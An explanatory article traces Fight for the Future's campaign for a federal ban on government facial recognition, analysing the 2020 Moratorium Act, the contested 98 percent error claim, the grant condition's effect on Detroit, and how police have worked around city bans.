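# Fight for the Future's support for a federal moratorium on facial recognition

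## Police facial recognition and the start of the campaign, 2019 to May 2020

Fight for the Future is a US digital rights group that has campaigned since July 2019 for a federal ban on government use of facial recognition. Facial recognition is software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to verify or find out who someone is. In June 2020 the group endorsed the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, a bill to halt federal use of the technology. The bill's sponsors have reintroduced it three times, most recently in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it.

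Holmes Wilson and Tiffiniy Cheng founded Fight for the Future in Worcester, Massachusetts, in 2011. Dunham (2016), in *Fight for the Future and Net Neutrality*, described a staff of ten who worked from different places, had no Washington office and relied on mass emails and purpose-built websites that let supporters press officials. The group became known for helping to defeat the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), copyright bills that critics expected to lead to online censorship. It then campaigned for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. For this campaign, it built a separate website on each of the 535 members of Congress and, by its own count, delivered 1 million of the 4 million public comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission. Wilson told Dunham that winning a new rule takes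 longer than stopping a bad bill, and Dunham found that the group had more trouble keeping its members engaged during the longer campaign. A federal ban on facial recognition is also slower work because Congress has to pass a law.

### How a police search works

To identify an unknown person, an officer submits a picture, perhaps a still from a security camera, to facial recognition software. The software converts the face into a template, a mathematical representation of the photo, and calculates how similar it is to the templates of photos in a database. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) describes these steps in a survey of federal law enforcement by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The officer gets back a candidate list of the faces that scored highest. The FBI's system held more than 30 million photos and returned between 2 and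 50 candidates, depending on how many the user requested, according to GAO (2016).

Many systems also have a similarity threshold, a minimum score that a face must reach to appear on the list. Without one, the software returns the most similar faces even when the person is not in the database. The Department of Justice advises police agencies to set a minimum and to override it only in emergencies.

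The threshold affects which errors are more likely. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), Britain's National Physical Laboratory ran photos of 401 volunteers against a database of about 180,000 images, most of them police custody photos. With the threshold in a middle band, the algorithm made no errors. It put the right person first in every search for someone in the database, and returned nobody when the person was absent. At a much lower setting, it wrongly matched the photo to someone else (a false match) in 5 percent of searches for absent people. At a much higher setting, it missed 5 percent of the people who were in the database. The volunteers' photos were mostly good, and the laboratory cautions that the images police submit vary in quality. The perfect scores are therefore an upper limit, and are little guide to how the algorithm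 would perform on a blurred still from a shop camera.

An officer then compares the candidates with the original picture and decides whether any of them is worth pursuing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a search alone gives police a lead to investigate, not a positive identification. The officer's review is an effective safeguard only to the extent that the officer judges independently of the software, and the Department of Justice warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's suggestion.

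All of this is one-to-many search, in which the software compares an unknown face with a whole database to find candidates. Unlocking a phone, by contrast, uses one-to-one matching, which only checks whether the face in front of the camera belongs to the phone's owner. In a one-to-many search, every stored photo is another chance of a false match, and the people in those photos usually don't know that the search took place. Police can also run these searches live, with cameras that check each passer-by against a watch list. Live search is the clearest example of face surveillance, the use of facial recognition to identify or track people, usually without their consent.

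Facial recognition was already well established in federal policing when the campaign began. The Government Accountability Office asked 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers about the years up to March 2020, and 20 reported owning a system or using someone else's.

### The launch of BanFacialRecognition.com

Fight for the Future opened the campaign on 9 July 2019 with a website, BanFacialRecognition.com, where visitors could write to their local, state and federal lawmakers. Days earlier, the Washington Post had revealed that agents of the FBI and of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had scanned millions of driver's licence photos without the holders' consent. San Francisco had also just become the first US city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. In its launch announcement, Fight for the Future (2019) called itself the first national organisation to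 demand a complete federal ban on government use, and pointed out that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Jim Jordan, political opposites in the House of Representatives, both saw a threat to civil liberties.

The American Civil Liberties Union and more than 60 organisations had written to a House committee in June to request a federal moratorium on the use of facial recognition by police and immigration authorities, according to Vice's *Digital Rights Group Says Facial Recognition Surveillance ‘Simply Should Not Exist’*. Fight for the Future went further. It wanted a "complete ban", and told Gizmodo that without one the technology would become so widespread that it might be too late to act.

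By then, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were also calling for regulation. Evan Greer, the group's deputy director, called this an "industry trap" in an interview for *Advocacy group launches national campaign to ban facial-recognition technology from government use* (Hellmann, 2019). She argued that a debate about rules assumes government agencies will have the software and skips the question of whether they should. On its website, the group said lobbyists wanted light regulation so that their clients could keep selling the technology.

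Amazon, at least, had a clear commercial interest. Hellmann reported that the company planned to keep selling facial recognition to police, and that its shareholders had voted down a proposal in May to stop sales to governments. Axon, which makes police body cameras, had declined to put the technology in its products, so the industry was divided. Greer's charge gives lawmakers a reason to be wary of rules that sellers draft, but a self-interested proposal can still be workable. Whether strict rules could work is a separate dispute, which intensified when the bill came back in later years.

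### The claim of 98 percent

The group also claimed on the campaign site that facial recognition identifies the wrong person up to 98 percent of the time. Biometric Update's *U.S. advocacy group launches campaign for national ban on government facial recognition* attributes the figure to reports that only 2 of 104 alerts to London's Metropolitan Police were correct. Vice repeated the percentage without giving the number of alerts.

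The figures are solid. Sharman (2018) got them from the force through a freedom of information request and reported them in *Metropolitan Police's facial recognition technology 98% inaccurate, figures show*. The police had used live cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and 2017 and at a Remembrance Sunday service, and 102 of the 104 alerts (98 percent) were false. According to Big Brother Watch's *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018), neither of the two correct alerts led to a wanted criminal. One person was on the carnival watch list by mistake, and the other was on a list of people known for repeatedly contacting public figures. The force told Sharman that it did not count the wrong alerts as "false positives" because it checked each alert a second time.

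The 98 percent figure is the share of alerts that were false. Saying that the technology is wrong 98 percent of the time is misleading, because readers will probably think it misidentifies 98 of every 100 people who walk past the cameras.

A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, makes the gap visible. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people. The software falsely matches 0.1 percent of them, or 100 people, and correctly picks out 2 who are wanted. The police receive 102 alerts, of which 100 are false:

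100 ÷ (100 + 2) = 98 percent

Yet 99.9 percent of the crowd went by without a false match. If the same software, in a crowd of the same size, picked out 200 wanted people instead of 2, there would be 300 alerts, 100 of them false. The "error rate" would drop to 33 percent with no improvement in the software, because more wanted people happened to walk by.

In July 2019, five days before the campaign's launch, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported on a University of Essex study of six later London trials. The researchers found that 34 of 42 matches, or 81 percent, were wrong. The police put the error rate for the same trials at 0.1 percent. Both figures were correct, because the police divided the errors by all the faces scanned rather than by the number of matches.

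The gap between the two measures is wider in newer figures. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or about 0.0003 percent. The deployments also led to 962 arrests, none of them on a false alert, so at most about 1 percent of the alerts can have been false. The British Transport Police then scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was wrong, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The two forces had about the same rate of false alerts per face scanned, but 100 percent of the transport police's alerts were false, which is the measure the campaign used in 2019.

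The figure also does not apply to the searches that American police run on a suspect's photo. If the FBI's system returns 50 candidates and one of them is the right man, the search has succeeded, even though 49 of the 50, again 98 percent, are wrong. The danger in these searches comes from what an officer does with the list.

The London result is still serious. The share of false alerts is what matters to an officer deciding whether to stop somebody, and in those first trials nearly all alerts were false. Police told Big Brother Watch that on one day of the 2017 carnival there were about 35 false matches, and that officers stopped around five of those people and asked them to prove who they were. Fight for the Future could have accurately written that 98 percent of the alerts in London's early trials were wrong, which would still have been a damaging criticism.

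### The coalition and the extension to private use

Later in July the group added a map of known uses and a toolkit for local activists. On 5 September it announced that other organisations had joined, among them Greenpeace USA, Color of Change, MoveOn and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. Fight for the Future's *30+ organizations plan grassroots push to ban law enforcement use* (2019) lists only 28 organisations, including the group itself, and Consumer Action, a member, wrote "nearly 30". Together they counted more than 15 million members, whom they planned to ask to email and call lawmakers. That figure measures the coalition's reach, and many of those members had presumably joined Greenpeace or MoveOn for reasons other than facial recognition.

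In November campaigners ran Amazon's commercial facial recognition software, Rekognition, in the halls of Congress and around Washington, making more than 13,700 scans. It correctly identified one member of Congress, Mark DeSaulnier of California. It also falsely identified 7 journalists, 25 Amazon lobbyists and the singer Roy Orbison, who died in 1988. As in the London trials, the error rate depends on whether it is calculated from matches or from scans. If those were all the matches, 33 of 34, or 97 percent, were false, but false matches made up only about 0.2 percent of scans. The stunt also showed lawmakers what being scanned without consent was like.

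Fight for the Future described the scans in its 16 December announcement, *Groups deliver more than 75,000 petitions calling for Congress to stop stalling* (2019). By then the coalition had grown to nearly 40 organisations. They had planned to deliver the petitions before a House Oversight Committee hearing on facial recognition, but the committee postponed it. Some of the petitions went to Senators Chris Coons and Mike Lee, who had just introduced a bipartisan facial recognition bill. Greer said that the bill's loopholes would authorise abusive police surveillance, the same objection she had made to the industry's proposals.

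While lobbying, the group also asked private venues to promise not to use facial recognition. Engadget's *40 music festivals pledge not to use facial recognition* (2019) reported that more than 40 festivals, including Coachella and SXSW, made that promise in October 2019. A campaign with Students for Sensible Drug Policy that began in January 2020 drew similar statements from more than 60 colleges, according to Fight for the Future's *Congress introduces legislation that effectively bans law enforcement use of facial recognition* (2020). Most of these festivals and colleges had little to give up, because the technology was not widespread at US music events or colleges, as the group acknowledged in *‘Facial recognition at festivals is dead’* (2019) and *Students & Activists Launch Nationwide Campaign to Stop Facial Recognition* (2020).

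A leak soon showed that such a promise might cover little. Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. A user uploads a photo of a stranger and gets back matching pictures from the public internet, with links to where they appeared. In February 2020 BuzzFeed News published details of Clearview's client list, which included more than 2,000 law enforcement agencies and employees of Macy's, Best Buy, Verizon and AT&T. Columbia University was also on the list, although it had told the group that it had no facial recognition on campus and no plans for any. The group guessed that university employees had used the service without the administration's knowledge.

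Fight for the Future responded the same day, 27 February, by widening its demands. Until then, it had asked lawmakers to ban government use of facial recognition. In *Clearview’s leaked client list shows why lawmakers must ban facial recognition surveillance* (2020), it also asked them to ban private individuals, institutions and corporations from using the technology in public places, for surveillance, or without the subject's "knowledge and affirmative consent". It gave unlocking a phone as an example of acceptable use.

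That exception is narrow. A phone's owner chooses to enrol a single face and can use a passcode instead. The group did not make the same exception for paying by face or for scanners that speed up queues, even though customers might agree to both, because it thought these conveniences get people used to handing over biometric data. Read literally, the demand would ban shops from offering face payment even to willing customers, since shops are public places. The group did not say whether it intended this.

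## The 2020 moratorium bill and the group's endorsement

In May 2020 a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man. The killing set off protests across the United States and revived concern about police use of facial recognition. In June three large technology companies pulled back from selling the technology to police. IBM stopped its sales indefinitely, while Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts, Vanian (2020) reported in *New bill would bar federal agencies from using facial-recognition technology*. Amazon's halt was to last a year. Microsoft promised to wait for a national law "grounded in human rights", according to The Appeal (2020), a criminal justice news site.

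Fight for the Future was sceptical of the companies' announcements. In *Amazon and Microsoft facial recognition “moratorium” is a public relations stunt* (2020), Greer predicted that Amazon would spend the year improving its software and then send lobbyists to argue for weak rules. She added that Amazon had marketed the technology to ICE and had not said whether the pause covered such agencies. Still, she took the announcements as a sign that facial recognition was becoming "politically toxic", which she credited to grassroots organisers.

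The group was also advising protesters on how to protect themselves from surveillance. Common Dreams (2020) reported that some 100 civil rights groups asked House leaders on 17 June to stop funding the surveillance technology that police were using on demonstrators. The next day Fight for the Future published *Local and national civil rights groups call on Detroit City Council* (2020), a set of statements against renewing the city's facial recognition contract. In it, Myaisha Hayes of MediaJustice said police were using the technology "to target, track and arrest protesters", though she gave no examples. Greer said it was "unthinkable" for Detroit to expand face surveillance when local officials elsewhere were cutting police budgets and reining in their departments.

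### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 24 June the Washington Post published an article by Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested that January. The American Civil Liberties Union, whose Michigan branch filed a complaint over the arrest, called it the first known case of its kind in the country. According to its account, *Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart*, Detroit police investigating the theft of watches from a shop sent a still from its security camera to the Michigan State Police. The state police searched their database of driver's licence photos, and the software wrongly picked out Williams.

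Detroit police then put his licence photo in a lineup and showed it to a security consultant for the shop, who chose Williams. The consultant had not witnessed the theft and used the same blurry footage. The lineup therefore added no independent evidence, since it repeated the software's comparison by eye and included Williams because of the software's mistake. Officers handcuffed Williams on his front lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for nearly 30 hours. During questioning, one officer conceded that "the computer must have gotten it wrong".

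Williams wrote that he would object to the technology even if it became accurate, because he did not want his daughters' faces in a government database or police coming to their door after a protest. His case supports one argument about errors and another about surveillance, and more accurate software would address only the errors.

The bill's sponsors and Fight for the Future both cited the arrest the next day. But a ban on federal use alone would not have prevented it, because a state agency ran the search on state photos for a city police department.

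### What the bill prohibited

Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley, all Democrats, introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 June. Besides the Williams case, they cited a federal study that found facial recognition was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white men. That figure is not typical of the study's results. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill a year later, Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium* noted that they were citing the study's worst-performing algorithm.

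The central term in the U.S. Senate's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (2020) is "biometric surveillance system", which means any software that performs facial recognition or other remote biometric recognition, live or on a recording or photograph. The other methods include recognition by voice and gait, but not by fingerprints or palm prints. Facial recognition covers any "automated or semi-automated process" that helps identify people or capture information about them from their faces. It also covers software that logs features of the face, head or body to infer someone's emotions, associations, activities or location.

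The bill covered software that merely "assists", so an agency could not have avoided the ban by leaving the final decision to an officer. It also had no exception for one-to-one matching. A federal employee who unlocked a work phone by face would arguably have broken the law, although the word "surveillance" leaves room for a narrower reading. Biometric Update wrote that the 2021 version would block border and FBI programmes only if those counted as surveillance. By contrast, Papers, Please!'s *Federal bills would restrict airport facial recognition* (2020) concluded that the 2020 bill would prohibit all or most of the biometric identification then in use or planned at airports and borders.

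Under the ban, no federal agency or official could "acquire, possess, access, or use" such a system in the United States, or use information from a system that someone else operated. Without the second restriction, FBI agents could have asked a state police force to run their searches. Papers, Please! pointed out that this restriction would also have stopped border and airport security agencies from using images from airlines' cameras. The ban covered contractors, and applied in airports, ports of entry and border zones, but not to federal activity abroad.

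Congress could permit a particular use, but only through an act that explicitly authorised it and set out:

- who may use the system, which biometric they may use, for what purposes, and which uses are prohibited;
- standards for handling the data, including retention, sharing, access and audit trails;
- audits of accuracy, minimum accuracy rates, and accuracy rates by gender, skin colour and age;
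- "rigorous protections" for privacy, due process and the freedoms of speech and association, and for fair treatment regardless of race, gender or religion;
- ways of making sure that agencies comply.

Customs and Border Protection already had limited legal authority to collect biometrics from foreigners leaving the country, but Papers, Please! doubted that the existing laws met these conditions. The conditions would not have bound later Congresses, which could have authorised facial recognition with weaker safeguards.

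The bill included several ways to enforce the ban. Anyone aggrieved by a violation could sue the federal government and seek actual and punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. The federal government could not use illegally obtained information in any investigation or proceeding, except one about a violation of the ban. Officials who broke the law could face retraining, suspension or dismissal. Federal law enforcement agencies could not spend federal money on these systems, and no federal agency could buy or use them with unallocated funds.

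The bill had few exceptions. It had none for emergencies, missing children or terrorism cases. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had run the accuracy study, could continue to test commercial systems.

The sponsors described some of these provisions too broadly in their announcement, *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation* (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, 2020). They wrote that the bill would keep illegally collected information out of "any judicial proceedings", but the rule bound only the federal government, so a county prosecutor could still have relied on a search by local police. They also wrote that the bill would let states and localities pass their own laws. The text expressly protected laws stricter than the federal ban. A state could have kept looser rules, or none, but would have lost a federal grant.

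### The grant condition, tested on Detroit

That grant comes from the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant Program. State and local governments receive Byrne grants under a formula based on population and violent crime, and can spend them on policing, courts, drug treatment and many other purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program* (2025). The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program, 2020* (2021) reports that the programme allocated about $244.2 million in fiscal 2020.

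The bill would have limited Byrne grants, from the first fiscal year after enactment, to state and local governments "complying with a law or policy" that was "substantially similar" to the federal ban.

If the bill had passed in the summer of 2020, Detroit would have needed a rule against acquiring, possessing, accessing or using facial recognition and the other remote biometrics by 1 October, when the federal fiscal year starts. Cancelling its own software contract would not have been enough, because the federal ban also covered information from other people's systems. A similar city rule would have had to stop detectives from sending pictures to the state police, as they did in the Williams case. A written policy could have sufficed instead of an ordinance, provided that the police obeyed it. Detroit would not have needed to give residents a right to sue, because the condition referred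 only to the ban itself.

The bill did not define "substantially similar". A city that banned most uses but allowed searches with a warrant might have argued that its law qualified, and the Department of Justice, which runs the programme, would presumably have had to decide.

If Detroit had kept its software, it would have given up about $974,130. That is the city's share for 2020 in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *2020 Michigan Local JAG Allocations*, although Detroit receives it as part of a joint award with its neighbours, who can agree to split the money differently. The department's chief financial officer, Nazarko (2020), in *Police Department FY 2021 Budget Presentation*, put the police budget for fiscal 2020 at $330,015,742:

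974,130 ÷ 330,015,742 = 0.3 percent

The grant was worth slightly more than one day of police spending, or the average pay and benefits of about 11 of the department's 3,337 positions. By forgoing it, Detroit police could have legally continued to use facial recognition. Nobody could have sued the city under the act, and local prosecutors could still have used the results.

The federal ban would also have stopped the FBI from searching its photo database for Detroit's detectives or using matches they sent. But Detroit would have lost this help whether or not it adopted its own ban, so the loss would have given it no extra reason to comply.

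Other cities had similarly modest sums at stake. New York City qualified for the largest local award in the country, $3.5 million. According to the Office of Justice Programs, the 1,362 eligible local governments shared $75.7 million, an average of about $56,000 each. State governments received $163.1 million, some of which they had to pass on to localities. A state could have responded to the pressure by banning the technology in every police department within its borders, but Byrne money is a small part of state budgets too.

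Fight for the Future announced that the bill "effectively bans law enforcement use of facial recognition in the United States". This was accurate for the FBI, ICE and other federal agencies, but overstated for state and local police, who make up most of American law enforcement and could have kept the technology at little cost. The group did describe the grant condition correctly in the same announcement.

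Some of its allies described the bill more carefully. The ACLU (2020) described a halt to federal use and funding, and The Appeal, which also supported the bill, wrote that the bill "incentivizes" states and cities to follow. Brandi Collins-Dexter of Color of Change expected the grants to "help move" state and local governments towards their own bans. Her claim is more plausible, because the money might have persuaded a city council already leaning towards a ban but would hardly have swayed a police department that valued its searches.

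The penalty was still heavier than the one in another proposal in the same Congress. Rep. Beyer's *Stop Biometric Surveillance by Law Enforcement Act* would have cut a government's Byrne money by 5 percent if it used facial recognition on footage from police body cameras. For Detroit, that would have been about $49,000.

### Why an abolitionist group backed a moratorium

Fight for the Future wanted facial recognition abolished, but a moratorium is usually temporary. In her endorsement, Greer said the technology "cannot be reformed or regulated". Yet the bill's conditions for lifting the ban, such as audits and accuracy standards, were a form of regulation.

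The group could support the bill because the moratorium had no end date. In its announcement, the group stressed that use would stop unless Congress passed a law to "un-ban" it. If the ban had expired after, say, five years, its supporters would have needed to win a second vote to keep it, whereas under an open-ended ban police and software companies would have needed a new law. Holmes Wilson, the group's co-founder, had found that stopping a bad bill is quicker than winning a new rule, and an open-ended moratorium would have left the group with the easier task of blocking bills to lift it.

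A halt that only Congress could lift would be much harder to reverse than one Amazon set for itself. Greer rejected the company's one-year halt as a "performative moratorium" in a statement that MediaJustice published. When Amazon extended the halt "until further notice" in May 2021, she objected in Fight for the Future's *Civil rights groups score Amazon win* (2021) that the company "could flip the switch" at any time.

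The word "moratorium" also suited people who did not share the group's aim. Merkley wanted a ban "until we have confidence" that facial recognition would not worsen racism or violate privacy, which could allow the technology to return. Jake Laperruque of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted to "press pause". Pressley, however, said the technology had "no place in our society".

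In June 2020, Greer had called the bill "exactly what we need right now". When the sponsors reintroduced it in June 2021, her language moved closer to Merkley's. Biometric Update quoted her as saying that lawmakers should support the bill "to at least put a pause on the spread of this technology" while the public discussed its effects. But the group had not lowered its goal. Its announcement the same day, *Congress Re-introduces Bill that Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2021), still described an effective ban.

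Greer was probably speaking to undecided lawmakers, who could accept a pause without accepting abolition. The risk is that a lawmaker who votes for a pause may expect to end it once the software improves, whereas Greer wanted a permanent ban however accurate the software became.

### The endorsement and the scorecard

Fight for the Future gave the bill its "full endorsement" the day it was introduced. It was one of 13 organisations on the sponsors' first list of endorsers, along with the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Color of Change. It also emailed supporters, asking them to write to their members of Congress. The email, *The House and Senate just introduced a bill* (2020), announced a bill that "would ban facial recognition", an even broader claim than the one in the press release. The bill did not restrict private companies. Greer acknowledged this in the press release,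 where she asked Congress to follow the bill with a ban on surveillance by corporations, schools and other private institutions.

Greer also appealed to Republicans who had defended civil liberties and privacy during the COVID-19 pandemic, saying they would "expose themselves as hypocrites" if they did not quickly endorse the bill. In 2019 the group had presented facial recognition as an issue on which left and right agreed. A year later the sponsors presented the bill mainly as a response to racism in policing, and Greer wrote of a "deeply racist criminal justice system". The protests gave the bill urgency, but this language probably made it harder for Republicans to support it.

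On 22 July the group and its coalition, by then 41 organisations, published an online scorecard showing which members of Congress had co-sponsored the bill. "We won't let politicians hide," Greer said in *Ban Facial Recognition activists launch congressional “scorecard” to name and shame lawmakers* (2020), and told lawmakers they were "either with us or against us". The group had used the same tactic in its net neutrality campaign and credited it with getting more members to state a position.

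Fifteen lawmakers had signed on by then, including the four who introduced the bill. *Coalition of endorsing organizations and Congressional co-sponsors grows* (2020), from the Office of Sen. Edward Markey, lists five senators and ten members of the House, none of them Republican. One of the ten, Eleanor Holmes Norton, represents Washington, DC, and cannot vote on the House floor. A scorecard embarrasses people most when they are in a small minority, but more than 500 members, including most Democrats, had not signed on.

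Eight more House Democrats joined later, for a total of 18, according to LegiScan's *US HB7356* (2020). The scorecard may have persuaded some of them, but no more senators joined. The House bill went to the Judiciary and Oversight committees the day it was introduced, and ProPublica's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (2020) records no major action after that. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee and died there too, according to LegiScan's *US SB4084* (2020).

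Republicans controlled the Senate, but Democrats controlled the House. On the day Jayapal introduced the bill, the House was about to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, the Democrats' main response to the protests. Its limits on facial recognition were much narrower than those in Jayapal's bill. It prohibited live facial recognition in police body cameras but let officers search the recorded footage later with a warrant, according to Nextgov's *Policing Reform Bill Would Prohibit Embedding Facial Recognition in Body Cameras* (2020). Greer had already opposed a warrant requirement in 2019, when Senators Coons and Lee proposed one for federal agencies.

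## Local bans and how they have held, 2019 to 2026

While the Moratorium Act sat in committee, city councils were passing their own bans. Fight for the Future supported these bans mainly from a distance. It offered local activists the map and toolkit it had put online in July 2019, and it publicised their victories. It also prompted phone calls and emails to Congress rather than to city councils, according to its release in Common Dreams, *California Senate Passes Bill to Stop Facial Recognition in Police Body Cameras* (2019). Greer credited the state Senate's vote to "groups on the ground in California".

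Local groups did most of the campaigning elsewhere too. The Register's *San Francisco votes no to facial-recognition tech for cops, govt* (2019) reported that the city's supervisors voted 8 to 1 for a ban on 14 May 2019. Fight for the Future opened its campaign nearly two months later. In Boston, the ACLU of Massachusetts, the Muslim Justice League and the Boston Teachers Union were among those who testified for a ban at a four-hour hearing, according to Privacy SOS's *Overwhelming Support For Banning Face Surveillance In Boston*. The ACLU of Minnesota supported the Minneapolis ban, and its *Act Now to Ban Facial Recognition in Minneapolis* (2021) thanks hundreds of residents who signed its petition, called council members or testified. In New Orleans, a local group called Eye on Surveillance drafted the original ordinance with a councilman. It is hard to tell whether the toolkit helped these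 campaigns.

Fight for the Future's role is clearest in Portland, Oregon. Lia Holland, a Portland resident who worked for the group, testified for the city's two ordinances. The group also joined PDX Privacy, a local group, and the ACLU of Oregon in signing a letter from 39 organisations, *Government use of face recognition technology in Portland, OR* (2020), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group. Fight for the Future's *Portland Enacts Strongest Facial Recognition Bans in US* (2020) reports that activists collected more than 1,200 signatures, but does not give the number of activists who were its own. The campaign was already under way when the group joined. The ACLU of Oregon had testified that January, and a city commissioner, Jo Ann Hardesty, championed both ordinances.

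### How many places had a ban

On 15 June 2021, Fight for the Future wrote that lawmakers in "more than a dozen cities, counties, and states" had acted. Two days later, it signed a letter to Congress, published by the ACLU of Northern California (2021), that listed 20 such cities and counties by name.

The totals are compatible, since 20 is more than a dozen, but the group's phrase was vaguer and understated the movement's reach, especially as it included states. The ACLU's *Grassroots Activists are Leading the Fight to Stop Face Recognition* (Ruane, 2021) listed Vermont and Virginia as states that had banned government and police use, which would bring the total to 22.

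The number of bans depends on what qualifies as one. The letter's total of 20 includes temporary moratoria but leaves out Pittsburgh, Alameda and Austin, which journalists have counted as having bans. MacMillan (2024), in the Washington Post, cited a trade group's count of 21 cities or counties and one state, Vermont.

### What five cities prohibited

| City | Council vote | Who had to comply | Main exceptions |
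|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | City departments, except federally regulated airport and port facilities | Results the city did not request, if it logs them |
| Boston | June 2020 | City departments, officials and contractors | Evidence about a specific crime that the city did not request; unlocking devices |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | City bureaus and, from January 2021, businesses open to the public | Uses necessary to comply with federal, state or local law |
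| New Orleans | December 2020; loosened July 2022 | City officials and agencies | Evidence that the city neither requested nor knew about |
| Minneapolis | February 2021 | City departments | Unlocking phones and entering secure buildings; a process for adding others |

Boston's ordinance most resembles the federal bill, which the sponsors introduced a day after the council's vote. Both cover software that only helps identify someone. Anyone can sue Boston over a violation and recover legal fees if they win, and employees who break the rule face retraining, suspension or dismissal. The EFF considers bans most effective when they define the technology broadly, let any resident sue and limit the use of information officials obtain in breach of the ban. Boston's does all three, although a successful plaintiff gets a court order rather than the damages the federal bill offered.

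The ban changed little for Boston's police. *Report of Committee Chair* (Edwards, 2020) states that the department did not use facial recognition because it considered the technology unreliable. Police were more concerned with keeping BriefCam, a program that summarises hours of video, and told the committee they could switch off its facial recognition.

Minneapolis police had used the Hennepin County Sheriff's facial recognition system 237 times in five years, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. The city council therefore barred them from asking others to run searches and from using the results, as Star Tribune's *Minneapolis passes restrictive ban on facial recognition use by police, others* explains. The police chief objected to how the council had drafted and approved the ban. The council has no power over the county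 sheriff, who kept the system.

San Francisco's supervisors narrowed their ban within months. Since a December 2019 amendment, the San Francisco Administrative Code has prohibited facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Departments may keep devices with built-in facial recognition that they cannot delete, as long as they do not use the feature. Under Proposition E, which voters approved in March 2024, police can use new surveillance technology for a year before asking the supervisors to approve a policy. The ban on facial recognition survived the vote because it overrides that permission.

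Portland went further than the others by including private businesses. The ban covers stores, restaurants and hotels, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Portland, Oregon Becomes First Jurisdiction in U.S. to Ban the Commercial Use* (2020). Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city over the measure by one journalist's account, and $24,000 by Fight for the Future's. The Portland Business Alliance sought exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers and concert venues. The council still passed both ordinances unanimously. Common Dreams (2021) reported that in April 2021 a coalition that included Fight for the Future called Portland's ban a "template" for regulating private use.

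Detroit kept its facial recognition technology, and the city council renewed the software contract in September 2020. Local activists had been pressing the council and the Board of Police Commissioners since at least 2019, and Fight for the Future had published statements against the renewal in June 2020. In 2021 the council adopted *Ordinance No. 2021-17* (City of Detroit, 2021), which requires departments to submit a report and go through a public hearing before they buy surveillance technology. This gives residents a chance to object to a purchase, but police can keep using the technology they already have.

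### Searches by other police forces

A city ban binds only the city's own employees, and police forces routinely share information. *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (The Markup, 2021) examined 17 bans. In six of the cities, including Boston and Pittsburgh, officials said police could still receive results from other agencies or from businesses. Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councilman, voted for his city's ban under protest and told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief believed her officers could use outside results, while an ACLU lawyer said the ordinance had no such exception. Without a court ruling or a clearer text, officers will probably follow the chief's reading.

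San Francisco shows how easily an exception for unrequested results can defeat a ban. In 2020 its police circulated a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion centre where federal, state and local agencies share information, ran the photo through its facial recognition software and sent back a name. Its director told The Markup that it runs such a search whenever it receives an identification request, so a bulletin that never mentions facial recognition can still produce a facial recognition result. The police said several officers had already recognised the man, and promised not to use such identifications in future.

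San Francisco police asked the fusion centre and the neighbouring Daly City police for at least five facial recognition searches in 2020 and 2021, MacMillan found. None produced a match. A police spokesman conceded that the requests violated the ordinance, although the wording of the 2019 amendment might seem to permit them because the searches ran on another agency's software. The department faced no consequences from the city. The cases came to light because the department must report its use of surveillance technology every year.

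Stricter wording did not prevent the same thing in Austin, Texas. The city's 2020 resolution also banned the use of "information obtained" from facial recognition, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. Yet MacMillan found that Austin officers received results from police in Leander, a suburb, at least 13 times, and had explicitly asked for at least six of the searches. "That's him!" one officer replied to a set of photos, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. The Austin department said it had never authorised the searches and would review them. The results were useful to detectives, which helps explain why they went around the ban. Five known requests in San Francisco and 13 results in Austin are small numbers for large cities, but police often leave facial recognition out of their reports, so the true figures may be higher.

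Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that a federal restriction would be the best way to close gaps in local bans. The Moratorium Act would close some of them by barring the FBI and federal staff at fusion centres from taking part in facial recognition searches. It would also apply at airports and borders, where San Francisco and Portland made exceptions for federal requirements. But Leander and Daly City could still run searches for neighbouring police if they gave up Byrne grants. Only a state ban, or a federal law that bound local police directly, would stop both cities from doing so.

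Congress could also weaken local bans. The June 2021 letter warned that technology companies and police associations were lobbying for federal and state laws that would override the bans. The Moratorium Act would leave stricter local laws in place, but a rival bill with lighter rules might not.

### A reversal and a private network in New Orleans

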